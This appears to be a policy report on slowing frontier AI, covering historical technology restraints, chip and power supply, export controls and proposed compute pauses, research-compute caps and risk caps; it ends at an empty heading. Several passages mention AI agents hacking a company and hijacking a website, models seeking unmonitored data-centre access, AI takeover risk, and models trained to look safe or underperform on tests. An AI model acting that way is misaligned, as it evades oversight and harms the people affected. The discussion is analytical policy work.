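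Whether competition pushes a rival forward also depends on how dangerous the rival thinks the technology is. Grace shows this with a simple game. Building costs a player 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. With no danger, it always pays to build. Now suppose that any building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, which costs both players 10. The average results for one player are:

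| | The other builds | The other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You abstain | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both abstain. With these payoffs, building is the better choice if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and abstaining is better if it is above 90%, whatever the other player does.

Machine-learning researchers in a survey Grace cites gave a median 5–10% chance of human extinction, which is low enough to produce a race in this game. But the game's payoffs are invented, and 10 units is a very small loss to assign to extinction. If the loss were 1,000 units, abstaining together would be stable at any risk above about 1%. We can't tell from the game whether real governments are in a race, but it does show that "they will build it anyway" is a claim about rivals' beliefs, which can change.

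If the leading country slows down, a rival that continues may slow down too. Replying to Sharpe's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that if the United States slowed down alone, it would narrow its lead over China and leave less room for caution later. Another commenter, Larks, answered that China might also slow down, because it would have less reason to hurry or because it has been copying American models and smuggling American chips. Shulman partly agreed about the copying but still expected the gap to close. If followers depend on the leader, the leader can delay frontier AI by slowing down even without an agreement, though it would lose some of its lead.

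### Acting early or acting late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change its course cheaply but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing course is expensive. He didn't think better forecasting would solve this. He recommended choosing technologies that let people notice and correct mistakes cheaply, and keeping alternatives available.

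The dilemma applies differently to each phase of AI. Businesses already rely on current systems, so withdrawing them would be costly. A government could delay superintelligence without taking a product away from anyone, because nobody relies on it yet, but it would have to act on evidence from weaker systems.

The evidence available to regulators has improved. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) describes OpenAI's agents hacking another company and hijacking a public website. Regulators can learn more from these incidents than they could have learned ten years earlier from any argument about hypothetical machines. A longer human-level phase would give them more time to learn from such systems before the next ones arrive, but this helps only if later systems pose similar dangers.

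### When people held back

The best-known cases of restraint differ a great deal in what they cost and how long they lasted.

| What people restrained | Who held back | For how long | What they gave up or used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | The biologists themselves, then research funders | July 1974 to February 1975, followed by strict rules | A few lines of research, with no product yet on sale |
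| Nuclear power | Regulators, voters and electricity companies in some countries | No US approvals to build reactors from 1978 to 2012 | Low-carbon electricity, replaced mostly by coal and gas |
| Genetically modified crops | European governments | No new EU approvals from 1998 to 2004, and little planting since | Easier pest and weed control; farmers used conventional crops |
| Human reproductive cloning | Lawmakers and scientists in dozens of countries | Since 1997, with no confirmed birth | A small fertility market, served by IVF and donors |
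| Biological weapons | The US from 1969, then most countries by treaty | More than 50 years, with serious violations | Weapons of doubtful use to states with nuclear arms |
| Mirror bacteria | Biologists, including some who had worked towards them | Since December 2024 | Some basic research and possible industrial uses |

The usual model for scientific restraint is the pause in research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different species. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health made these precautions a condition of funding in 1976 and relaxed them over the following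 years.

The rules had less effect once money was involved. By 1978 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. The start-up Genentech won by building the gene chemically, which the rules didn't cover. Rivals at Harvard, who wanted to use natural human DNA, had to take their experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. Restraint probably changed who came first more than when the product arrived. Homeland Security News Wire draws a similar contrast with AI, arguing that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

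Safety fears explain only part of the American slowdown in nuclear power, because opposition coincided with rising construction costs and weaker growth in electricity demand. France built most of its reactors during the same decades, and China later started a large programme. But a country that stops building something can find it hard to start again. American builders lost practice, and the two reactors that regulators approved in Georgia in 2012 came into service about seven years late.

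Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops also did little to hold back the technology worldwide. By 2019 farmers elsewhere were planting about 190 million hectares of them, and European farmers were feeding imported modified soya to their animals. Golden Rice, which scientists engineered around 2000 to reduce vitamin A deficiency, fared much worse. The Philippines approved it for farmers only in 2021, and a court halted it in 2024. It had few rich customers and no powerful company that needed it to succeed.

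Human cloning is harder to reconcile with the inevitability argument. The cloned sheep Dolly, announced in 1997, was the only success in 277 attempts, so safety alone was a good reason not to try it on people. But there is still no confirmed human clone, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Grace finds it striking that countries, without much explicit coordination, have held back from altering human reproduction even where it might make them more competitive. When a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, China imprisoned him.

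Biological weapons show how an agreement to restrain a technology can fail. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. It then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The programme continued into the early 1990s, and the treaty had no inspections that could have exposed it. American restraint survived partly because the Soviet weapons gave Moscow no decisive advantage over a country with nuclear arms. A secret AI project that could speed up its own research might give a country such an advantage.

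Mirror bacteria would be made of molecules that are mirror images of those in ordinary life. Immune systems and natural predators might not recognise them, so they could spread unchecked. In December 2024, when the technology was probably at least a decade away, 38 scientists urged colleagues not to create them. This is close to the easiest moment for control in Collingridge's dilemma, because no industry depends on mirror bacteria and researchers can still make most of the useful mirror-image molecules without them. For the same reason, we can't tell from this case whether researchers would hold back from a technology they were strongly tempted to build.

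The attempt to restrict encryption failed more clearly. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit strong encryption, but people abroad could write and copy the software on ordinary computers, and in 2000 the government dropped most of its export controls. A finished AI model is also a file that people can copy, but unlike writing encryption software, making the next frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips.

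### When people hurried

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that money and political priority greatly affect when a technology arrives. Physicists in several countries knew about nuclear fission by early 1939, but the United States tested a bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949 with help from spies, Britain in 1952 and France in 1960. Fear of a German bomb had prompted the Americans to start, but Germany kept its own programme small and never came close to building one.

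The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, and more than four fifths of that went on plants for producing uranium and plutonium. Its managers didn't know which production method would work, so they paid for several at once. But they couldn't pay to find out in advance that plutonium from their reactors would make the simplest bomb design unworkable. They learned this from the first samples in 1944 and had to reorganise the laboratory around a much harder design.

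Some of the same physicists had earlier slowed the spread of their own discoveries. Grace describes how Leo Szilard and others arranged for journals to delay publishing findings so that Germany wouldn't learn from them, but to record who had made each finding first so that scientists still got credit.

Covid-19 vaccines arrived even faster. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. Governments paid companies to build factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed results as they came in. But the speed also depended on decades of earlier work on messenger RNA and related viruses.

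Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, so testing and manufacturing took up most of the year. Trials needed tens of thousands of volunteers, two doses weeks apart and enough natural infections to compare the groups. American regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. Grace counts this as restraint too, since many people died waiting for the vaccine.

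In both projects, money sped up the work people could do in parallel, but helped much less where one step depended on the result of another. AI companies can likewise buy more chips and run more experiments at once, but some safety questions, such as how an AI agent behaves over months of real use, take time to answer however much a company spends.

### Is restraint normal, and is it wise?

Grace uses a longer list of cases, including fracking, geoengineering, recreational drugs and medical research, to argue that people often slow technologies out of caution. One example is a US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. She says the bacterium kills 500,000 people a year. She also suspects that people who worry about AI risk tend to dismiss any delay that isn't permanent, even though regulation and public distaste often slow things by much more than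 a year or two.

Her list is good evidence against the idea that slowing down is unheard of. It is weaker evidence of how likely an attempt is to succeed, because she chose examples that showed restraint, and several of them delayed a technology's use in some countries more than they delayed its invention anywhere. Sharpe, who also collects historical examples, concedes that the analogies with AI are imperfect.

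Hanson, by contrast, argues that every big change is unprecedented in some way, and that regions that blocked big changes have on average done badly. So he thinks anyone who wants to block one should have concrete reasons to expect it to be unusually harmful, and that the usual claims about AI don't meet that standard. The post gives no figures for the regions' losses, but the burden of proof he proposes is reasonable for most technologies.

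*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* adds that AI may come to drive most economic growth, so pausing it now would be like pausing electricity in 1880. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) emphasizes the benefits to people alive today, who would get better medicine and greater prosperity sooner.

The electricity comparison fits a ban on AI better than a delay at the frontier. One reader replied that even if AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027, using existing systems in areas such as robotics would push growth above 5% a year. The post's author doubted that robots would spread so quickly, and noted that limits on chips would also hold back robotics. The loss from a delay therefore depends partly on whether it leaves enough compute to use existing AI.

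A reader of Overcoming Bias raised the further problem that when one region blocks a technology, people there can see what they are missing by looking at its neighbours, but a worldwide pause would allow no such comparison. This weakens Hanson's evidence about how harmful a global pause would be. It also makes a mistaken pause more dangerous, since nobody would see the benefits they were losing.

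Hanson also says no committee has ever waited until a change seemed good and then allowed it, because blocks tend to become indefinite. Recombinant DNA is a counterexample, at least in the United States, where the authorities loosened their rules as evidence of safety accumulated. Drug regulators do much the same every year, though Hanson's warning fits nuclear power better.

These objections are about whether delay is wise, and they assume it is possible. Anyone who fears that a pause would never end must accept that one could start. Hanson himself says that opponents of change have often succeeded. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* estimated a 10–50% chance of legal limits that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

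### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

Restraint lasted longest where people gave up little. Couples who couldn't have children had alternatives to cloning, and nuclear-armed states had little use for anthrax. AI customers also have an alternative to stronger models, because current systems will still do most of the jobs they need done. Developers have no such alternative, because they have made enormous spending commitments and each expects a stronger model to help it build the next one.

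Support from the people doing the work helped in 1974 and again with mirror bacteria. AI has more such support than most industries ever have. More than 1,200 employees have asked for tools to slow development, and Homeland Security News Wire reports that the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. But their companies are commercial rivals, so their position looks more like that of the insulin teams in 1978 than that of Berg and his colleagues.

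Frontier AI is harder to define than a cloned baby or a mirror bacterium because its abilities are uneven and increase gradually. Regulators would have to choose a threshold, and companies would have reasons to dispute it.

Regulators of nuclear power could see what they were regulating, because reactors are large, expensive and hard to hide. The same is true of frontier AI for now, because it needs data centres full of specialised chips that only a few companies can afford. For regulators, this is its biggest advantage over encryption, but the advantage shrinks as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

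The clearest obstacle to slowing AI is that rival countries want it. The United States could give up biological weapons without feeling much weaker, but it and China both expect AI to bring military and economic power, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of falling behind. Shulman notes that each government could stop its own companies if it thought they were about to build something that would overthrow it. Unless both governments come to fear this, a delay of months or a few years at the frontier is more plausible than one of decades, judging by the historical cases.

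## How money, chips and electricity move the dates

Money brings more capable AI sooner mainly by buying chips and the electricity to run them. With more of both, a developer can train larger models and run more experiments, some of which lead to better methods. The resulting models attract customers and investors, who pay for the next round of chips. Governments and investors can speed up or slow this cycle, but their decisions can take years to affect the best systems.

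### How much companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, by Tom's Hardware's count. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts their plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion and projects about a trillion dollars in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. J.P. Morgan estimates worldwide investment in AI alone at $900 billion in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026).

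Training compute has grown faster than the four companies' spending, which is growing only about 1.8-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about fivefold. For training runs to keep growing at the old rate, companies would have to make up the difference by using chips that do more per dollar and by putting a larger share of their chips into one run. That share can't exceed 100%, so compute growth could slow even if nobody tries to slow it.

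The money may also run short. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell 70% in a year to about $62 billion, and Fitzgerald notes that only Microsoft's was still positive in the third quarter. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that spending by the big cloud companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, leaving them about $163 billion short, which they would have to borrow or raise by selling shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had its worst day ever on the stock market in October after reporting how much cash it was using. But investors can't be relied on to limit spending, because they also worry about companies that spend too little and fall behind, as CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* points out.

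If investors lost confidence, AI development would probably slow but not stop. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* compares the boom with the railway manias and the fibre-optic boom of the 1990s, which ruined many investors but left behind networks that people later used. Data centres would likewise remain usable if their owners went bankrupt. Companies would have less money for new chips, but they could keep using the old ones, perhaps at much lower prices.

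### What money can't hurry

C.C. Wei, the head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, joked to his customers that he had no more wafers to share with them. TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. It is investing $60–64 billion in 2026, less than a tenth of what the four big technology companies are spending. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC has nearly 20 factories and packaging plants in development.

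Those plants will take a while to add supply. TSMC announced its Arizona site in 2020, and the second factory there, though already built, won't start volume production until the third quarter of 2027. One of its new factories in Taiwan won't begin until 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). The supply of advanced chips over the next two years therefore depends mostly on decisions TSMC has already made. Packaging, which connects finished chips so they can work together, has become a separate bottleneck.

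Getting electricity can take even longer. TechRadar's *America is building data centers* reports that the ratings agency Moody's found companies can build data centres much faster than utilities can extend the grid, with some projects facing delays of up to seven years. Developers have asked American utilities to connect 1,066 gigawatts of data centres, equal to about 83% of the country's utility-scale generating capacity. TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to only about 28% of this, partly because developers file the same project with several utilities. When the utility Exelon began asking for financial guarantees, the data-centre demand it considered highly probable fell from 18 gigawatts to 11.

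Announced plans are therefore a poor guide to how much compute will exist. Goldman Sachs thinks only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers*. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, lists local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment as obstacles. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply one of Oracle's largest projects. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending estimate by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity, and its chief executive has warned that the company could end up with chips it can't plug in.

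Companies can get round some of these obstacles by spending more, for example on a power plant next to the data centre. But if every supplier is already at full capacity, an extra billion dollars mostly moves one company ahead of another in the queue.

### What slower compute growth does to a date

An invented example shows how much a slowdown in compute might matter. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the improvement in methods, so a company that has twice the chips and needs half as much compute for the same result has four times the effective compute. Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. Then:

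years to the milestone = log(1,000) ÷ log(yearly compute growth × yearly improvement in methods)

If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the milestone arrives in about 2.8 years. If compute growth falls to twofold and methods improve as fast as before, the milestone arrives in about 3.9 years, a delay of 13 months. The last two rows of the table drop the assumption that methods keep improving at the same rate.

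| Compute growth per year | Improvement in methods per year | Years to the milestone | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.8 | none |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 2-fold | 1.7-fold, because researchers run fewer experiments | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 2-fold | 4-fold, because scarcity makes efficiency more valuable | 3.3 | 0.5 |

The third row assumes that progress in methods depends entirely on growth in compute for experiments. When compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, compute doubles once a year rather than twice. If methods slow down in the same proportion, everything takes twice as long. In the fourth row, researchers respond to the shortage by working harder on efficiency. They would have to improve methods sixfold a year to cancel the slowdown completely.

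*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives some support to both. Better methods have so far helped mostly with very large training runs. In the paper's extreme case, these methods add to ability only while a developer has enough compute to use them, so once compute stops growing, ability eventually stops rising too. But the paper suggests that a long shortage could lead researchers to develop methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

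The answer also depends on how fast methods are improving now, which nobody knows well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. If methods are improving sixtyfold a year, halving the rate of compute growth would delay the milestone in the example by only about two months.

### Published projections

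Whitfill and colleagues use the logic of the table's third row in their model, in which AI that can complete month-long tasks is delayed from 2029 to 2033. In the model, ideas get harder to find, so a company needs more and more experiments to keep improving its methods at the same rate. In the long run, methods improve at a rate proportional to the growth in compute for experiments.

The model also assumes that the length of task an AI can complete rises as a fixed power of effective compute. To check this, the researchers compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which share the same methods but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, task length rose with compute in a roughly straight line, although the line flattened at the top. The researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive. They also sketch a version in which research labour helps improve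 methods. The result is the same if labour growth slows along with compute growth, but the delay would shrink if AI kept adding labour.

The AI Futures Project's model includes AI's contribution to research. In one run, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 if compute keeps growing, and superintelligence follows about 16 months later. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrives in 2039, and superintelligence takes well over five more years.

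If growth stops at the start of 2029 instead, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, only about a year late, because companies keep the chips they have already bought and are close to building it. The wait from then to superintelligence still grows to about four years, so a late stop makes the human-level phase much longer but postpones it only a little.

These results depend on the model's estimate that about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from compute for experiments. The model also leaves out AI's help in designing better chips, so it probably slightly understates how much stopping compute growth would delay superintelligence. In this run, the Automated Coder arrives later than Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of mid-2028. If he is right, stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 would be more like the late stop than the early one, and the delay might be a year or two instead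 of nine.

### Policies that add to supply

Subsidies for chip factories are the slowest way for a government to speed up AI. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the United States set aside $39 billion for chip manufacturing and awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion of it for Arizona. TSMC's first factory there began volume production in late 2024, about four years after TSMC announced it. The grants were small compared with what AI companies now pay for chips, and they probably did more to change where TSMC built than how much it built. If Congress approved a new subsidy in 2027, it might not add chips until after 2030. That would be too late to bring forward the Automated Coder on Kokotajlo's forecast, though it could shorten later phases.

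Faster permits and power connections can have an effect sooner where a company already has chips waiting. If a utility connects a finished data centre a year early, the chips inside it start running a year early. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, but the order doesn't remove the need for transformers, turbines or the consent of states and towns.

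IFP wants the government to be able to slow automated AI research if it becomes dangerous, but it also recommends that Congress make sure companies can build data centres in America and get enough electricity. It argues that a larger lead over China would give the United States more time to manage the risks. This makes sense only if the government later uses some of the lead to slow down, because otherwise more data centres just bring the next phase closer.

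Public research programmes are too small to compete directly with frontier companies. The American National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives university researchers access to computing they couldn't otherwise afford. Such programmes are most likely to affect the dates by developing methods that need less compute, which companies can copy once they are public. The same money could also pay for safety research, so a programme's effect depends a good deal on what it funds.

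### Data-centre moratoria

Texas has become the largest test of whether a government can slow AI by blocking construction. About a quarter of America's planned AI construction is there. In September 2026 Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data-centre permits until the state's grid operator had audited existing applications. This put almost a fifth of the national pipeline at risk of delay, according to The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms*.

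Two months later Abbott lost his seat to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passed protections for residents (Bickerton, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, 2026). About 40% of planned US data center capacity is in states that want some kind of pause (Stock and Thornton, *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting to Hit Pause*, 2026). Analysts told CBS News that Democratic victories in several governors' races would probably slow construction across the country (*Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*, 2026).

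Hinojosa's complaints are about water, electricity and residents' lack of a say, not about superintelligence. Legislators could satisfy many of them by making developers pay for grid upgrades and use less water, after which building could resume. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect her victory to raise the cost of data centres in Texas more than it reduces their number. Dan Ives, an investment analyst, is more pessimistic and thinks 10% of the data centres planned across the country will not be built.

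Even that would barely change the dates if it happened only once. In the example above, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so losing a tenth of all compute would delay the milestone by about two weeks, and losing half would delay it by a little over three months. The delay would be longer if running fewer experiments also slowed progress in methods. But to delay the milestone by years, a moratorium has to keep reducing the growth of compute.

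A ban on new data centres also has to cover enough places to slow AI development. Neil Osnato, founder of Persistence Analytics Group, says in The Insider's *После выборов регулирование дата-центров в США стало политикой штатов* that restrictions may move projects elsewhere without removing the demand for them. A national ban would stop companies from moving projects between states, but not from building abroad. Companies could also keep training models in existing data centres unless the ban closed those too.

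### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The chip restrictions limit what Chinese companies can buy now. The machine restrictions limit how many good chips China can make for itself, so their effect comes later but could last longer.

Both have gaps. Chinese companies have smuggled in chips, and LaC News24 notes that the rules don't prevent them from using advanced chips remotely in other countries. The policy has also changed several times. In December 2025, for example, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers. IFP recommends closing the gaps in the chip rules, tightening the machine rules, and helping American companies stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, known as distillation.

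In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months. The estimate compares released models. American companies' unreleased models are stronger, so the gap between the best systems in each country may be larger.

It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from export controls. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. This is good evidence that the controls hurt at least one leading company. But American companies also had a head start, more money and larger cloud businesses, so they might have led anyway. Distillation lets Chinese developers catch up using fewer chips, so a seven-month gap could mean that the controls do little, or that they do a lot and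 distillation hides much of the effect. Chinese developers also bought chips before each new restriction took effect, which delays the effect of a shortage on their models.

No country with free access to American chips resembles China in talent and investment, so researchers lack a close comparison. They could instead ask whether Chinese developers fall further behind on abilities that need the most compute, but they would still have to separate the effect of the chip shortage from companies' choice to specialise in cheap models.

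The date of the next phase depends more on who is ahead than on the size of the gap between American and Chinese companies. While American companies lead, slowing their Chinese rivals with export controls doesn't delay the most capable AI. The controls may even bring it forward slightly, because TSMC has no spare capacity and can sell American companies the chips that Chinese ones aren't allowed to buy. They could help to delay it indirectly if a more secure lead persuaded the American government to slow its own companies.

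### Who goes without when compute is short

Limits on compute affect hospitals and small businesses as well as frontier laboratories, because the same chips can serve customers or train new models. IFP's main objection to banning data centres is that a ban, while slowing AI research, would also prevent people from using new AI resources to solve other problems.

A loss of compute could hurt customers more than research. Gan's reference company uses 45% of its compute to serve customers and the rest for research. If it loses a fifth of its compute and protects all its research, it has to cut what customers get by 44%. If it shares the loss evenly, customers and research each lose a fifth. A company has reason to protect research if it expects its next model to put it ahead of its rivals, and to protect customers if it is short of cash.

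Companies have little spare capacity to absorb such a cut. Hindustan Times' *The new maths* reports that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, said even $220 billion of investment would not provide enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and that he expected the same in 2027. Better methods would ease the shortage. Meta says its Muse agents need a lot of compute, but expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Existing services could then run on fewer chips, although this would also free chips for research. To slow research without cutting services, a government would have to limit what companies do with the compute they already have.

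## Rules that would slow frontier development

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested four ways for the US government to limit what companies do with their compute. The government could order a pause, set minimum shares of compute for customers and published safety research, keep the newest models out of AI research, or cap the risk each company may create. The group would start with the pause, which needs the least preparation, and then replace it with either the minimum shares or the restriction on the newest models. The risk cap would come last, once there were people able to run it.

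All four rules work best with auditors who can see roughly what a company's own employees see. METR had this kind of access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that a company can cooperate while the findings do it little harm, then restrict access once an audit would interfere with training. Another reader compared this with banking, where examiners have a legal right to enter and can arrive unannounced. Auditors enforcing a slowdown would need the same right, since the company would have much more reason to keep them out.

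### A pause and minimum shares of compute

During the pause, auditors would check that a company's chips were either idle or answering outside customers' requests, not training or testing new models. They wouldn't have to judge which research was acceptable, so the government could set up the audits quickly. A pause lengthens whichever part of the takeoff period it falls in, though progress may speed up once the pause ends.

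A company could get around the pause by having a friendly customer use its model to generate and grade training data, then sell the data back. All of this would formally count as customer use. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers. It thinks whistleblowers might be enough to enforce this if the penalties were harsh, but would prefer auditors.

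The share rule lets some research continue. In the group's example, at least 70% of compute goes to customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Gan's reference company gives capability research ten times as much.

Auditors would struggle to police the safety share because much research makes models both safer and more capable. The group would therefore require companies to publish the work they count toward it. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay the full cost of research that every competitor could also use. Auditors would check that the company had published its results and code, and would decide which details, such as a model's architecture, it could keep secret.

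Companies may keep their best methods out of published research because rivals will read it, which could make the safety work less relevant to their real models. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it to 25% once the arrangement worked.

### Keeping the newest models out of research

The older-models rule would bar models less than nine months old from AI research, so auditors would need to know when each model finished training. They would also have to look at what newer models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

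Both judgements leave room for evasion. One AI Futures Project reader noted that it is hard to say when training ends. A company could declare a model finished and keep improving it through small updates, or describe research as ordinary software work. Exemptions for safety research and monitoring would be useful, but companies could mislabel other work to qualify for them. The group would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to abuse.

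The share rule and the older-models rule slow different parts of the takeoff period, and Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how much. The table assumes that total compute grows fourfold a year, that companies would otherwise use half of it for capability research, and that each rule starts at the Automated Coder. It also uses the AI Futures Project's assumption that published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so capability research gets the equivalent of 10%.

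| Part of the climb to top-expert-dominating AI | Months at full speed | Months under the share rule | Months under the older-models rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11 | 19 | 14 |
| Second quarter | 4 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Third quarter | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Last quarter | 1 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Whole takeoff period | 18 | 28 | 26 |

The share rule adds about ten months, but eight of those come in the first quarter of the climb and only about a week comes in the last quarter, again because total compute keeps growing. If compute grows fourfold a year, a company limited to using 5% of its compute for research has as much research compute after 20 months as it had at 50% when the rule began.

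The older-models rule adds slightly less time overall but more than doubles the length of the last quarter, when a nine-month-old model is furthest behind the newest one. The AI Futures Project considers late months more valuable because moving too fast is more dangerous then and better AI is available to help with safety research. It thinks a well-run risk cap would use the time better than either rule.

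All these numbers depend on Gan's assumption that AI makes research ten times as productive over the period. If AI helps much less, the older-models rule will hardly slow anyone down. The group counts this in the rule's favour, since people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose it. The rule would probably also give the public access to new models before companies used them for their own research. But one reader worried that capabilities would build up without enough real-world evidence of whether the models were aligned.

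### Capping risk instead of speed

The risk cap would require companies to keep the chance of catastrophe below a set limit. Several independent assessors would estimate the risk from a company's plans for the coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1% monthly limit on the risk of "existential" catastrophe, by which it mainly means an irreversible AI takeover.

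The group gets this number by supposing that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies at the limit for 18 months, the total comes out close to that:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

The group admits that the 1% limit is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and an air crash is a far smaller disaster. The group still thinks companies might struggle to meet the limit with their models changing so quickly.

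A monthly limit also allows more total risk the longer the period lasts. Over 28 months, three companies each running a 1% risk per month would create a total risk of about 57%. If regulators expected the limit to slow development, they would have to set it lower to keep the total risk the same.

Assessors would examine each company's safety case, a structured argument that its plans are safe enough. The safety case might include what the company would do if a training run produced a far more capable model than expected, or if a model tried to get unmonitored access to a data centre. A company could meet the limit without slowing down, for example by withdrawing a misaligned model or paying for better monitoring. If risk rises with capability, the limit would slow companies most late in the takeoff period.

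It would also be the easiest of the four rules to get around. A company could hide bad evidence, train its models to look safe in tests, or pressure the assessors. It's unclear whether anyone can estimate such risks well enough, and METR's published assessment of several companies' risks contains no numerical estimates. Despite these problems, Mowshowitz is most interested in this option in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, and likes the idea of adding a minimum share for safety research.

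*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that even measuring what models can do is becoming difficult. Models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the results no longer separate them, and Cisco's chief AI scientist told Axios there was "a crisis in benchmarking". This would also weaken the share rule, because the AI Futures Project wants regulators to adjust the shares according to how fast capabilities are rising. Companies could also train models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by training a model further on research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appeared.

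### Limiting the amount of research compute

Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a yearly cap on each company's research compute, with a tax that rises steeply as the company approaches the cap. Unlike a limit on the share of compute used for research, a limit on the amount doesn't let a company use more for research as it buys more chips.

By Gan's formula, freezing research compute at its level when the Automated Coder arrives would stretch the takeoff period from 18 months to about 32. The last quarter would take nearly three months instead of one. The delay is longer than under the share rule, even though the company keeps all the research compute it started with. Calero would let the cap rise over time, so his version would add less time.

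He adds a separate cap on the size of any single training run, because a company could otherwise put its whole yearly allowance into one run. Limiting final training runs alone would leave most experiments untouched, since final runs use only about a tenth of research compute, according to the one estimate he cites.

Calero intends the cap for dangers that might appear suddenly, such as losing control of a model, and the tax for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt. Suppose an hour of research on a chip costs $2 and is worth $5 to the company. A 100% tax raises the cost to $4, so the company still does the research. A 200% tax raises the cost to $6 and stops the research, but only until better methods make the hour worth more than $6. The tax therefore weakens as AI improves. It also allows the research that companies value most, which is good for the economy but may be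 bad for safety if the most valuable research is also the most dangerous.

Auditors could check a company's figures by subtracting the compute its customers use from the total it owns. The company might respond by describing research as customer service. Calero's limit on single training runs is partly a defence against this, because a giant run is harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments. The company might also split into several firms, each with its own allowance. To prevent that, regulators would have to add up the compute of related firms.

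He prefers limiting research over data-centre moratoria or a flat tax on all AI use, both of which would also hold back weaker and mostly harmless systems. To address unemployment, however, he tentatively suggests taxing the use of the most capable models. That tax would partly work against the share rule, which depends on customers using the compute freed from research.

### Moving resources once research becomes dangerous

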